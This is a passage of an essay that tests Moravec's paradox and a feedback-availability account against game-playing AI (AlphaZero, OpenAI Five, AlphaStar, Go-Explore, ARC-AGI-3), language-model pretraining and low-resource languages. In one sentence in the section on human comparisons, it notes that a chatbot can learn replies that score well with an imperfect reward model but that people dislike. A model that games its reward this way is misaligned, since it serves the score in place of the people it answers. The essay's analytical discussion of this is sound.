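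Some recent studies come closer to a proper test, though on narrow sets of tasks. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compared how hard individual puzzles, such as mazes and sudoku, were for people and for three AI models. The average correlation between people and a model was 0.59 to 0.72, about the same as between two models. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of computer use, 76% of tasks that would take a person over two hours were hard for AI agents, compared with 44% of tasks that would take under half an hour. Both results contradict the popular version of the paradox.

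Among similar tasks, how hard a task is for humans seems to be a fair guide to how hard it is for models, but it underestimates how hard perception is for the models tested in three papers. *OSWorld 2.0* attributes the agents' trouble with short tasks to the demands of seeing and interacting. *Artificial Effort* (2026) gave 23 language models tasks that economists use to measure effort. The models averaged 100% at addition but struggled to count zeros, a visual search that people find undemanding. In *CogToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about other minds, models scored below 30% on a group of perception tasks where human experts always agreed on the answer.

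Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, took a much broader scope, covering about 19,000 work tasks from a US government database. Management, science and engineering scored as more open to automation than construction and maintenance. But language models produced the scores by rating each task on factors drawn from Erdil's account, so the index shows what that account implies rather than which tasks AI can do.

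### How a defender of Moravec can reply

A defender of Moravec can point out that he compared reasoning with perception and movement, and never claimed that every task hard for people was easy for machines. Tic-tac-toe and stock prices don't count against that narrower claim.

Narayanan's own history of computer vision also supports the defence. Object recognition improved sharply around 2012, and Narayanan warns that robotics could do the same. But by Narayanan's account, most of the ideas behind the breakthrough dated from the 1980s, and the breakthrough had to wait for graphics chips. A task that needs decades of hardware progress after the ideas are in place is hard in Moravec's sense. Moravec's later notes, *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describe robots starting to drive long distances at speed as their computing power grew from 1 million to 100 million instructions a second in the 1990s.

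This reply creates a problem for the defender, though, because household robots should have arrived by now if computing power were the only obstacle. A single AI chip from 2024 roughly matched Erdil's estimate of the brain's processing power, which is at least ten times Moravec's.

The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence for Moravec. In January, Narayanan described AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research as "still very much unsolved", and within months AI systems were proving results that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs don't contradict the suggestion about missing graders, because a computer can check a formal proof but has no comparable way to check a legal argument.

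### The circularity problem

The difficulty of folding laundry can explain why robots learned it late only if there is evidence of that difficulty other than the late date. If "difficult" means "learned late by AI", any order of arrival would fit the explanation. If robots had mastered laundry in 1990 while chess remained unsolved, chess would count as the difficult task.

Human difficulty, formal complexity and evolutionary age avoid this circle in a narrow sense, since a researcher can assess them without knowing any AI dates. But none of them measures how hard a task is for a machine to learn. Each needs separate evidence that it corresponds to machine difficulty, and using the dates as that evidence would make the argument circular again. The number of attempts needed is the only one of the four that measures the difficulty of learning directly. A researcher can give the same learner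 two tasks, with feedback of the same quality, and count the attempts each one takes.

The learner's body also has to be good enough. Newman (2026) notes in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors, and that no robot hand matches its combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability. A robot could therefore fail at folding no matter how well it learns.

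Keeping the quality of feedback the same is harder than it sounds, because the number of attempts depends heavily on how much each result reveals. A lock with four dials, each numbered 0 to 9, has 10,000 possible codes. If the lock only opens or stays shut, finding the code takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, ten attempts are enough to find the same code, since you can turn all four dials together.

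Machine learning has similar cases. One type of network failed to learn multiplication with standard training but learned it when trained on worked steps. *GEPA* (2025) describes a method in which a language model improves its own instructions using written feedback on its attempts, rather than just a score. The method outperformed a standard reinforcement learning method with up to 35 times fewer attempts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written feedback, because reinforcement learning changes the model's weights and this method changes only the instructions.

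Using the same grader for two tasks doesn't solve the problem either, because a learner that nearly always fails gets little useful feedback, as the earlier pass-rate calculation showed. The fairest comparisons are therefore between tasks that give similar learners similarly useful feedback, such as two board games that a program can simulate and score with the same amount of computation.

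## Games: equally cheap practice, different arrival dates

Computers reached champion level at chess and Go 19 years apart, although both games take very little computation to simulate, so ease of getting feedback cannot alone explain the order in which capabilities arrived. Several video games don't fit that explanation either. Learning programs struggled for years with some games that ran very fast, yet mastered one that ran only at normal speed using a modest number of consoles.

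### Why chess came before Go

Deep Blue scored positions with a hand-written formula. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar formula in the modern program Stockfish. The program measures features of the position, such as the pieces each side has, how freely they can move and how safe the kings are, then multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. With the values that beginners learn, a rook is worth 5 points and a knight 3, so a player who has won a rook for a knight is 2 points ahead. The formula is unreliable in the middle of an exchange, so the program plays out any captures before applying it.

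In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) points out that a chess program can count pieces, but no simple count works for an arbitrary Go position. A large group of stones may already be doomed, and its fate can depend on stones across the board. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), even professionals could not put into words what makes a position good, so programmers had little to copy.

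Searching further ahead could not make up for this, because a Go player has about 250 legal moves each turn. Looking four turns ahead means considering 3.9 billion lines of play, compared with 1.5 million in chess.

From 2006, Go programs improved by using the simulator differently. They judged a position by playing the game out from there many times with random moves and counting the wins. This works tolerably in Go because the board fills up and every game ends, although random play leaves out most of what matters in a position.

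AlphaGo replaced much of this guesswork with neural networks. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes its training. One network learned to predict the moves in 160,000 games by strong amateurs, which brought it to a good amateur level. A copy then practised against earlier versions of itself until it beat the original 80% of the time. Its games supplied 30 million positions, each labelled with the eventual winner. A second network learned from these positions to estimate who was winning, and so served as the scoring formula that nobody had been able to write.

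### One method for both games

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without any human games. It used the same method for all three:

1. For each move in a practice game, the program explores 800 continuations. Its network suggests which moves to try and estimates the result of the positions they lead to.
2. The program picks its move according to how often the search visited each option, then does the same for the other side.
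3. At the end, the rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the result and to suggest the moves that the search preferred.

For each position, the last step reduces the quantity:

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

Here *v* is the network's estimate of the result, pₐ is the probability it gave to move *a*, and πₐ is the share of the search that went to that move. The second term supplies the move-by-move corrections mentioned earlier. The final term discourages large weights θ.

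In the 2017 experiments, AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. It used 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips to generate the games. It took 4 hours to overtake Stockfish at chess and 8 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol at Go. The later paper, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), gives the same 9 hours for chess but much longer times for Go, with 30 hours to overtake that version of AlphaGo and 13 days of training in all.

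By the later figures, Go took 35 times as long as chess. But most of that time went on choosing moves, which does not count towards the computing needed for feedback. Applying the rules of either game takes very little computing, while AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds to search 800 continuations in chess and 200 milliseconds in Go.

The number of training games also doesn't show which game was harder to learn, because the experimenters fixed the amount of training in advance, at 700,000 steps for each. AlphaZero needed 300,000 steps to pass Stockfish at chess and only 165,000 to pass AlphaGo at Go, but Stockfish was already far stronger than any human, while that version of AlphaGo had only just beaten one of the best Go players.

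AlphaZero used the same method to learn each game separately, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Difficulty or a missing method?

Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, evaluated positions with a hand-written formula. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, learned to evaluate them, so the 19-year gap is between programs built by different methods. Among programs that learned to evaluate positions, success at Go came first. AlphaZero overtook the best conventional chess program more than a year after AlphaGo's win.

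People had tried learning methods in chess much earlier. NeuroChess, from 1995, used the same family of methods as TD-Gammon but won only 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaGo's kind of network suits Go better than chess. A pattern of Go stones means much the same anywhere on the board, whereas a pawn's moves depend on where it stands, and a queen can cross the board in one move.

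Whether chess or Go is harder therefore depends on the method. Go was much harder for programs that relied on hand-written scoring rules, but it is hard to say which game is harder for programs that learn their own. Defenders of the difficulty explanation can fairly reply that Go needed a more sophisticated method because it is the harder game. But difficulty in this sense depends on the tools of the time, so nobody in 1997 could have used it to predict when the next tool would arrive.

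Computing power mattered too. Nobody in 1997 had anything like 5,000 AI chips, so knowing AlphaZero's method would not have been enough. Better methods have since reduced the computing power required. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode on rebuilding AlphaGo, the roboticist Eric Jang credits the open-source program KataGo with cutting it 40-fold in 2020 and says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing now does what once cost DeepMind millions. The computation needed to apply Go's rules in a practice game hardly changed in that time.

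### Dota 2: 45,000 years of practice

Dota 2 is a much bigger test of what practice can do. Two teams of five compete on a map, with each player controlling one hero. They collect gold to buy equipment and try to destroy a building in the enemy's base. A typical match lasts about 45 minutes, and players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, chose an action for each hero every 0.13 seconds. That is about 20,000 actions per hero in a match, compared with around 80 moves in a chess game.

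In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report that their program played its latest version in 80% of its practice games and older versions in the other 20%. Older opponents matter because strategies in many games beat one another in a cycle, as Yin and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. A program that plays only its latest version can learn to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, and end up back at rock.

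Winning or losing is very little information to extract from 20,000 decisions, so the developers added rewards for things that human players agree are good. A win earned 5 points and each unit of gold 0.006, while a hero's death cost 1. Three adjustments made these numbers more useful:

- The program subtracted the other team's average reward, so that one side's gain was the other's loss.
- It shrank every reward except the win bonus as the game went on, multiplying it by 0.6 for each ten minutes, because powerful late-game heroes would otherwise collect most of the points. A reward half an hour in counted for about a fifth of its original value.
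- It shared rewards within the team. A hero that earned ρ received (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄, where ρ̄ is the team's average. If one hero earned 1 point and its teammates nothing, a τ of 0.3 gave 0.76 to the earner and 0.06 to each of the others. The developers raised τ to 1 during training, at which point everyone got an equal share.

In a smaller experiment, the developers rewarded the program only for the final result. It needed much more practice to reach a given level than it did with additional rewards, but it still learned to beat a hand-coded opponent consistently, so playing many games could partly make up for less informative rewards.

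OpenAI Five trained for 180 days, spread over ten months, and used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day, so the total was about 7 × 10²² operations. OpenAI reported in *OpenAI Five Defeats Dota 2 World Champions* (2019) that the system had practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, or 250 years for every day of training.

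OpenAI achieved this by running many practice games at once, each at about half normal speed, which let the same machines run slightly more than twice as many games. At that speed, 250 years of play a day requires about 180,000 simultaneous games, which roughly matches the 80,000 to 172,800 processor cores that Berner and colleagues report.

Some games took up to two hours, so if the program had waited for complete games played by its newest version, it could have updated only once every two hours. OpenAI instead sent play for training in pieces of about 30 seconds, and used the program's own forecasts of future reward in place of the missing ending. TD-Gammon used its forecasts the same way between moves.

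The simulator also came with compromises. OpenAI Five read the game's data directly, partly because drawing the screen for every practice game would have multiplied the computing required. It supported only 17 of the 117 heroes and followed hand-written rules to buy equipment.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days. It won 7,215 games and lost 42, to 29 teams. Its win rate was 99.4%, or 99.0% without the 3,140 wins in which the human team abandoned the game. Practice against itself had made the program very strong but had not covered everything that people would try.

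OpenAI spent much of the ten months working out how to train the program, while Valve, the game's publisher, kept changing the rules and OpenAI kept revising the program's design and rewards. Once these were settled, OpenAI trained a new program from scratch in two months, using 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original computing. The new program beat the first in over 98% of games. Designing the environment and the training method can take far more time and computing than the final training run.

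OpenAI Five and AlphaStar also learned to play such long games without hierarchical learning, in which a program learns multi-step routines and then chooses among them, although experts had expected the games to require it. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, found its absence surprising. They could nonetheless predict from OpenAI Five's internal activity which buildings it would attack 30 to 90 seconds later. Existing methods at a larger scale overcame part of what had looked like a special difficulty of long games.

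### StarCraft II: fewer years and more human records

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached a level comparable to OpenAI Five's in the same year, with much less practice. It played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. According to DeepMind's January 2019 account of an early version, each agent had up to 200 years of play, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five.

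AlphaStar had an advantage because it first learned to imitate people. The version that ranked above 99.8% of active players began by training on 971,000 recorded human games, according to Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Imitation alone brought it above 84% of players. The recordings cost DeepMind little because people had already played the games for their own reasons.

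It then trained in a league, where some agents tried to win overall and others tried to find their weaknesses. This addressed the rock-paper-scissors problem more thoroughly than playing against old versions did. The two projects differ in too many ways to tell how much practice the human games saved. The number of years also doesn't reflect that DeepMind trained many agents at once.

### Gran Turismo: practice at normal speed

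The racing game Gran Turismo Sport ran only on PlayStation 4 consoles and only in real time, so Sony's AI researchers could not speed up practice. Their program, Gran Turismo Sophy, still learned to race better than some of the world's best players. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature*.

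The program learned to get around a track within a few hours. Within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human drivers in the researchers' comparison group. It then trained for nine days or more, accumulating over 45,000 hours of driving, until its lap times stopped improving.

Fitting 45,000 hours of driving into about 11 days requires about 170 cars driving at once. A console can simulate a race with 20 cars, so nine fully used consoles would be enough. Sony had access to more than 1,000, which mainly let it run many experiments at once. In the earlier cost model, *t* stayed at its real-world value, and the speedup came entirely from increasing *P*.

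Real-time practice was enough partly because feedback was frequent. The program earned reward for its progress along the track many times a second and lost some for leaving the course or hitting things, so it could learn that it had taken a corner badly without finishing the race. Its 45,000 hours of practice amount to about five years, roughly 1/9,000 of OpenAI Five's.

| System | Game | Practice | Use of human play |
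|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Chess | 44 million games | None |
| AlphaZero | Go | 21 million games | None |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2 | 45,000 years | Only to vary the equipment bought in practice |
| AlphaStar (early version) | StarCraft II | Up to 200 years per agent | Imitated recorded games first |
| Gran Turismo Sophy | Gran Turismo Sport | 45,000 hours, or about 5 years | None |

Sophy learned to drive fast laps before it learned to race well against others. In July 2021 it had the best lap times, but a team of human champions beat its team by 86 points to 70. After the researchers changed its training, including the opponents it practised against, its team won the October rematch 104–52. A simulated car is much easier to practise with than a real one because crashes do no physical damage.

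### Montezuma's Revenge: fast practice without reward

Montezuma's Revenge, a 1980s Atari game, posed the opposite problem. The player explores an underground temple full of traps and gets no points until reaching the first key, which takes a long series of correct moves. Computers can run Atari games much faster than the original machine did, yet DeepMind's general game-playing program scored zero on this one in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015). The program had practised each game for the equivalent of 38 days, and it played many of the others at a human level.

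More speed would not have helped. If the first key required just 12 correct choices in a row from the 18 possible joystick actions, random play would succeed once in 18¹² attempts, or about once in a million billion. At 10,000 attempts a second, the first success would take about 3,700 years on average. The real game is easier because many paths reach the key, but the chance of success still shrinks exponentially as the path gets longer.

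Go-Explore, a method from the ride-hailing company Uber's AI laboratory, changed how the program explored:

1. Keep an archive of the different situations reached so far, treating screens that look alike when heavily blurred as the same situation.
2. Pick one from the archive, favouring those that the program has visited least.
3. Return to it by loading a saved copy of the game.
4. Take random actions from there, and add any new situations to the archive.
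5. Once this has found a high-scoring route, train a network to follow the route even when the game varies slightly.

*Go-Explore: a New Approach for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) reported an average of more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best. When the algorithm was given some knowledge of the game, such as which room the player was in, its average passed 650,000 and its best run beat the human world record.

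The simulator was no faster than before, so the improvement came from the method. But the method depended on resetting the simulator exactly to an earlier state, and a robot can't be reset that way. A later version of Go-Explore learned to return to promising states on its own, so it no longer needed saved copies, but it required more learning.

### NetHack: a fast simulator and a misleading score

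NetHack is a dungeon game drawn in text characters, and its simulator can run thousands of moves a second. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) released *The NetHack Learning Environment* to offer a hard problem that takes less computing than Dota 2 or StarCraft II. The game generates a new dungeon each time, death is permanent, and winning can take tens of thousands of moves. Human players usually study guides written by others before they win.

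A 2021 NetHack competition compared learned agents with programs that followed hand-written rules in the same simulator. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) reported that the hand-written programs won by a large margin and that no entry came close to finishing the game. The rule-writers had supplied knowledge that the learned agents could not discover.

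Part of the difficulty with NetHack was the feedback. Winning is the only outcome that really counts, and a beginner never wins. The in-game score changes much more often, but a player can raise it by killing monsters without getting any closer to winning. Feedback on each move therefore took little compute, but useful feedback took a lot, much as in language-model tasks with very low pass rates.

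Language models had knowledge of the guides but did not immediately do better. In *BALROG* (2024), a collection of game tests, the best model made less than 2% of the possible progress in NetHack. These results show that a fast simulator was not enough for the learners of 2021 or the language models of 2024. Scores on another set of unfamiliar games have changed quickly since then, so the results are poor evidence about the models of late 2026.

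### ARC-AGI-3: from under 1% to 100% in eight months

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of coloured squares and has to work out the controls, rules and goal by trying things. People can solve every game, and simulating the games takes very little computing power.

For a few months, ARC-AGI-3 looked like a clear counterexample to the feedback explanation. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a leading model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. The score compares the number of actions a model takes on each level with the number people needed the first time they played. A model can't make up for slow understanding by trying thousands of times, so a fast simulator gives it little direct help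 during the test.

By November that gap had closed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In September, GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Evaluating the model at its highest-scoring setting cost about $19,000, even though the environment itself is nearly free.

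Much of the rise came from letting models remember what they had done. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official setup. Zeng and colleagues had models, in effect, build their own simulators from a small number of real moves. The models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked the program against what happened, and used it to plan. They scored about 99% on the public games without retraining.

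Scores still depend heavily on the setup. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Smaller systems have also improved. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard using a single graphics card. It never trained on the test games, and learned about each one only by keeping files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses.

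None of this required millions of attempts at the games being tested. Models had learned skills elsewhere, including writing code and forming hypotheses, and needed only a few actions to apply them. Some of those skills may have come from practice on similar games, which developers can easily build, and we cannot tell from the scores whether models relied on that practice or on more general ability. ARC Prize also points out that its games have fixed goals and respond the same way every time a player takes the same action, so a player who works out a rule once can rely on it for the rest of the game.

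## Language: a capability learned from recorded text, without a simulator

TD-Gammon could start from random play because every game of backgammon ends with a winner. A conversation has no winner, so two random text generators talking to each other would have no feedback on which one had spoken better. GPT-3 got its feedback from text that people had already written, and by 2020 it was writing short news articles that readers could barely tell from human ones.

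### Every word as a graded attempt

During pretraining, a language model takes in a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is already on the page, so grading takes almost no work. The penalty for each prediction is:

loss = −ln p

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. Suppose the text "She filled the kettle and put it on the" is followed by "stove". If the model gave "stove" a probability of 5%, the penalty is 3.0. If training raises that to 50%, the penalty falls to 0.7. The same rule can train a wide range of skills, because predicting the next word can require geography in one sentence and arithmetic in another.

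This feedback is noisy, since "hob" would have been as good an answer as "stove", but it is plentiful and immediately available. In reinforcement learning, an attempt of 100,000 tokens may receive a single score, while the same amount of recorded text supplies 100,000 corrections. Each correction can also carry more information, because identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys up to 17 bits, compared with at most one bit for a pass or fail.

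Meta's Llama 3 had a training set of about 15 trillion tokens, according to TeamDay's *Andrej Karpathy*. One pass through it gives about 15 trillion graded predictions. AlphaZero played 44 million practice games of chess, with roughly 3.5 billion moves in total, about 4,000 times fewer than Llama 3's predictions.

### Who paid for the text

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to hire people to write such a dataset from scratch. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute, with almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so for 15 trillion tokens:

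15 trillion × 0.75 = 11.25 trillion words

11.25 trillion ÷ 1,800 words an hour = 6.25 billion hours

6.25 billion hours × $3.85 = $24 billion

That is about three million people writing full time for a year. The cost works out at 0.16 cents per prediction, roughly a hundredth of the illustrative cost of a robot attempt. The assumptions are deliberately low. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing. At the encyclopaedia's actual rate, Llama 3's text would be worth about $9 trillion.

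Developers paid very little of the cost of producing this text, because people had written it for their own reasons. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that replacing the text would cost at least ten times as much as training for all 64 models they studied, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. In the earlier cost model, *F* was enormous, but others had already covered it, as they had for the protein structures used to train AlphaFold. Developers can't count on this for skills that people rarely write down. Even for text, lawsuits from authors and licensing deals with publishers may raise the price.

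### What a record leaves out

Recorded text shows what other people did, but a learner also needs to know what happens when it acts itself. A model can read thousands of recipes without finding out how its own attempt at one would turn out. When it writes, it may make a mistake that no human author would have made, and then it has to continue from text unlike any in its training data.

Chess is a measurable example. On the Elo scale, a strong club player rates about 1800 and the world's best about 2800. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) discusses a small language model, built by Karvonen, that was trained on games in which a strong chess program always played White. The model's estimated rating was 2000 as White but only 1301 overall. A program that learned by self-play would have practised both sides.

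A model trained on records of what people did also tends to learn what those people could already do. AlphaGo reached a good amateur level by imitating human games, then improved further by playing against itself. A model can do somewhat better than the typical person it learns from when people make different mistakes. If 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six bad ones, a model that picks the most common move will always choose the best one. But if most players make the same mistake, the model will learn that mistake.

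Richard Sutton, who developed temporal difference learning, thinks AI should rely much less on human records. TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) describes Sutton's alternative, a system that learns by interacting with its environment, driven partly by curiosity, and keeps learning after release. Karpathy accepted some of the criticism but doubted that AlphaZero proves Sutton's point, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

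OpenAI's early Universe project supports Karpathy's side. It aimed to build agents that used web pages through a keyboard and mouse, and Karpathy, who worked on it, later judged it "way too early", according to Web Directions' *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The agents had an environment to practise in, but they earned rewards too rarely to learn much. A pretrained model starts with enough knowledge to succeed occasionally, so reinforcement learning has successes to reinforce.

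### Human comparisons

A model that has only learned to continue text may respond to a question with more questions, as if it were writing an exam paper. Developers correct this partly by asking people which of two replies they prefer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), from OpenAI, describes how these choices trained the *reward model* for ChatGPT, a second network that scores replies. For a conversation *d* and two replies *c₁* and *c₂*, it estimates:

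P(person prefers c₂) = σ(M(d, c₂) − M(d, c₁))

M is the score, and σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. If the second reply scores 1.5 and the first 0.5, the estimated chance that a person prefers the second is 73%. If the person chooses the first, training raises its score relative to the second's. Reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

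This feedback is much scarcer than text. If a comparison takes two minutes of a person's time at $20 an hour, a million comparisons take about 33,000 hours and cost about $670,000. Each comparison provides at most one bit of information. A reward model trained on these comparisons can score any number of new replies using only computation. Because it replaces the human rater, it is the closest thing to a simulator in a chatbot's training. If it imitates the rater poorly, the chatbot learns to produce replies that score well but that people don't like.

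Training on people's comparisons of model outputs made language models more useful, but it doesn't explain their fluent writing. GPT-3 already wrote fluently without this training, more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, which used it.

### Languages with little text

Children reliably learn whatever language they grow up with, and *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (Shani, Reif and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is no universal ranking of languages from easy to hard. But the amount of written text varies enormously from one language to another. Languages therefore allow a fairly direct comparison of the two explanations, because difficulty stays roughly constant while the supply of feedback changes.

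*Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026) tested models on pairs of sentences in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ by one word form, such as a verb ending, which makes one of them ungrammatical. A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows average results for the largest model in each of six families, before any training on human preferences or instructions.

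| Tokens in a public web archive | Languages | Examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 100 billion | 7 | English, Russian, Spanish | 98% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | Portuguese, Dutch, Turkish | 94% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | Gujarati, Welsh, Breton | 83% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | Abkhaz, Gothic | 65% |

The archive, Common Crawl, is a substitute for the models' training data, which their developers have not released. The last group also includes dead languages such as Gothic. Training on more text overall doesn't remove the gap. Alibaba's Qwen 3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects but scored only 63% on the last group.

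The later training stage, which includes human comparisons, lowered accuracy by about three percentage points in both the top and bottom groups. That drop is 7% of the models' above-chance accuracy on grammar in the top group and 18% in the bottom group.

Models also tend to translate better in languages with more web text. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had 53 models translate English sentences into 29 other languages and back, then measured how much of the meaning survived. The logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in translation quality (a correlation of 0.86). The number of speakers is a poor guide to that share. Tagalog has roughly 80 million speakers but relatively little web text, because the Philippine internet is mostly in English.

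Language models do worse on languages such as Turkish, which build long words from many parts, than on languages like English. Harder grammar could explain this, but so could a shortage of text. In *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, Arnett (2024) found that the gap shrank most when the training datasets were the same size, after adjusting for the extra bytes some languages need to store the same content. Arnett concluded that a language's word structure does not make it inherently harder for a model. Shani and colleagues also blame design choices, such as ways of splitting text into tokens that suit English best, so the amount of text is not the whole explanation.

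Evolutionary age does not explain the gap between Spanish and Breton either, because speaking the two languages draws on the same evolved abilities. Erdil may be right that fluent chatbots came before capable robots because language is a recent skill.

In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) found that leading open models scored above 88 out of 100 on their translation test for languages with plenty of text, but below 50 for those with little. They treat 80 as the minimum for a faithful translation. The gap can look much smaller on general-knowledge tests. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page reports that on one such test in Yoruba, Claude Fable 5.2 achieves 98.5% of its English score, and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 achieves 87.0%. Skorobogat and colleagues found that such tests mostly measure knowledge and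 reasoning, and that models usually reason in English whatever the language of the question.

The gap is narrowing, however. Burkert and colleagues found that successive models lose less meaning in languages with little text. Transfer from better-recorded languages probably explains part of this improvement. Most languages still lag far behind. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) classed 2,191 languages as having a very low digital presence, and found that every model tested was more accurate on questions about languages with a greater digital presence.

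### Chess in language models

Karpathy used GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 at chess as his example of how developers' choices shape a model. In the transcript included in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he attributes the improvement to a large amount of chess data in GPT-4's pretraining. The accompanying summary, which a language model wrote and Karpathy checked, says only that the data may have contributed.

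OpenAI's paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* confirms that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, all between players rated 1800 or higher. It doesn't say how many games there were or whether GPT-3.5 was trained on similar ones.

The size of the improvement also depends on which GPT-3.5 model you compare with GPT-4. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* first rated ChatGPT at around 1000, then added a correction that GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a version that continues text instead of chatting, played at 1800 to 2000. Willison (2024) summarises a theory from the blogger Dynomight that presenting a game as a chat makes a model's moves much worse. Some of the apparent jump to GPT-4 may therefore come from the format.

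Later results better support Karpathy's broader point. *LLM CHESS* (2025) estimated the rating of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, on its low setting, at only about 758 in full games. A language model trained specifically for chess reached about 2630 in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*. The tests differ, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. General models have since improved, and Kelly (2026) reports in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that Google's Gemini 3 models play much better than the previous generation. Chess had easily obtained feedback throughout, but such feedback only makes a capability possible, and a developer still has to use it.

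### Does the wider thesis still exclude anything?

Language is a counterexample to the claim that capabilities arrive early only when a fast simulator exists. Broadening the claim from fast simulators to plentiful feedback of any kind would account for language, but it would make the explanation as circular as calling a task difficult because AI learned it late. People leave records of almost everything they do, so whenever AI masters a task, someone can look back and find a plentiful source of feedback.

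Karpathy's account has widened in a similar way. In November 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called verifiability the "most predictive feature" of what AI can learn. The 2026 summary offers a rough formula:

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

This fits more cases, including chess, but nobody has defined units for the four factors. Outsiders also rarely know how much attention a developer gave a skill, and may infer it from how good the model is.

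The wider thesis makes testable predictions if researchers estimate how hard it is to get feedback on a skill before they know how well AI does at it. Models should not be better at Abkhaz grammar than at Spanish grammar. Training a model on many more good chess games should improve its chess. A skill with no simulator, useful records or reliable grader should not arrive before similar skills that have all three, unless the model can draw on something it learned elsewhere. A model that only imitates records should not greatly surpass the best people who made them.

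The strictest version, in which the order depends only on how easy feedback is to get, already failed on chess and Go. A weaker version can allow for differences in method, but its defenders could still explain away almost any exception as transfer. If a model became fluent in Abkhaz, for example, they could say that the skill came from other languages. Researchers could test this by training a second model without those languages and seeing whether its Abkhaz got worse.

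## Code, mathematics and computer use: tasks a program can check

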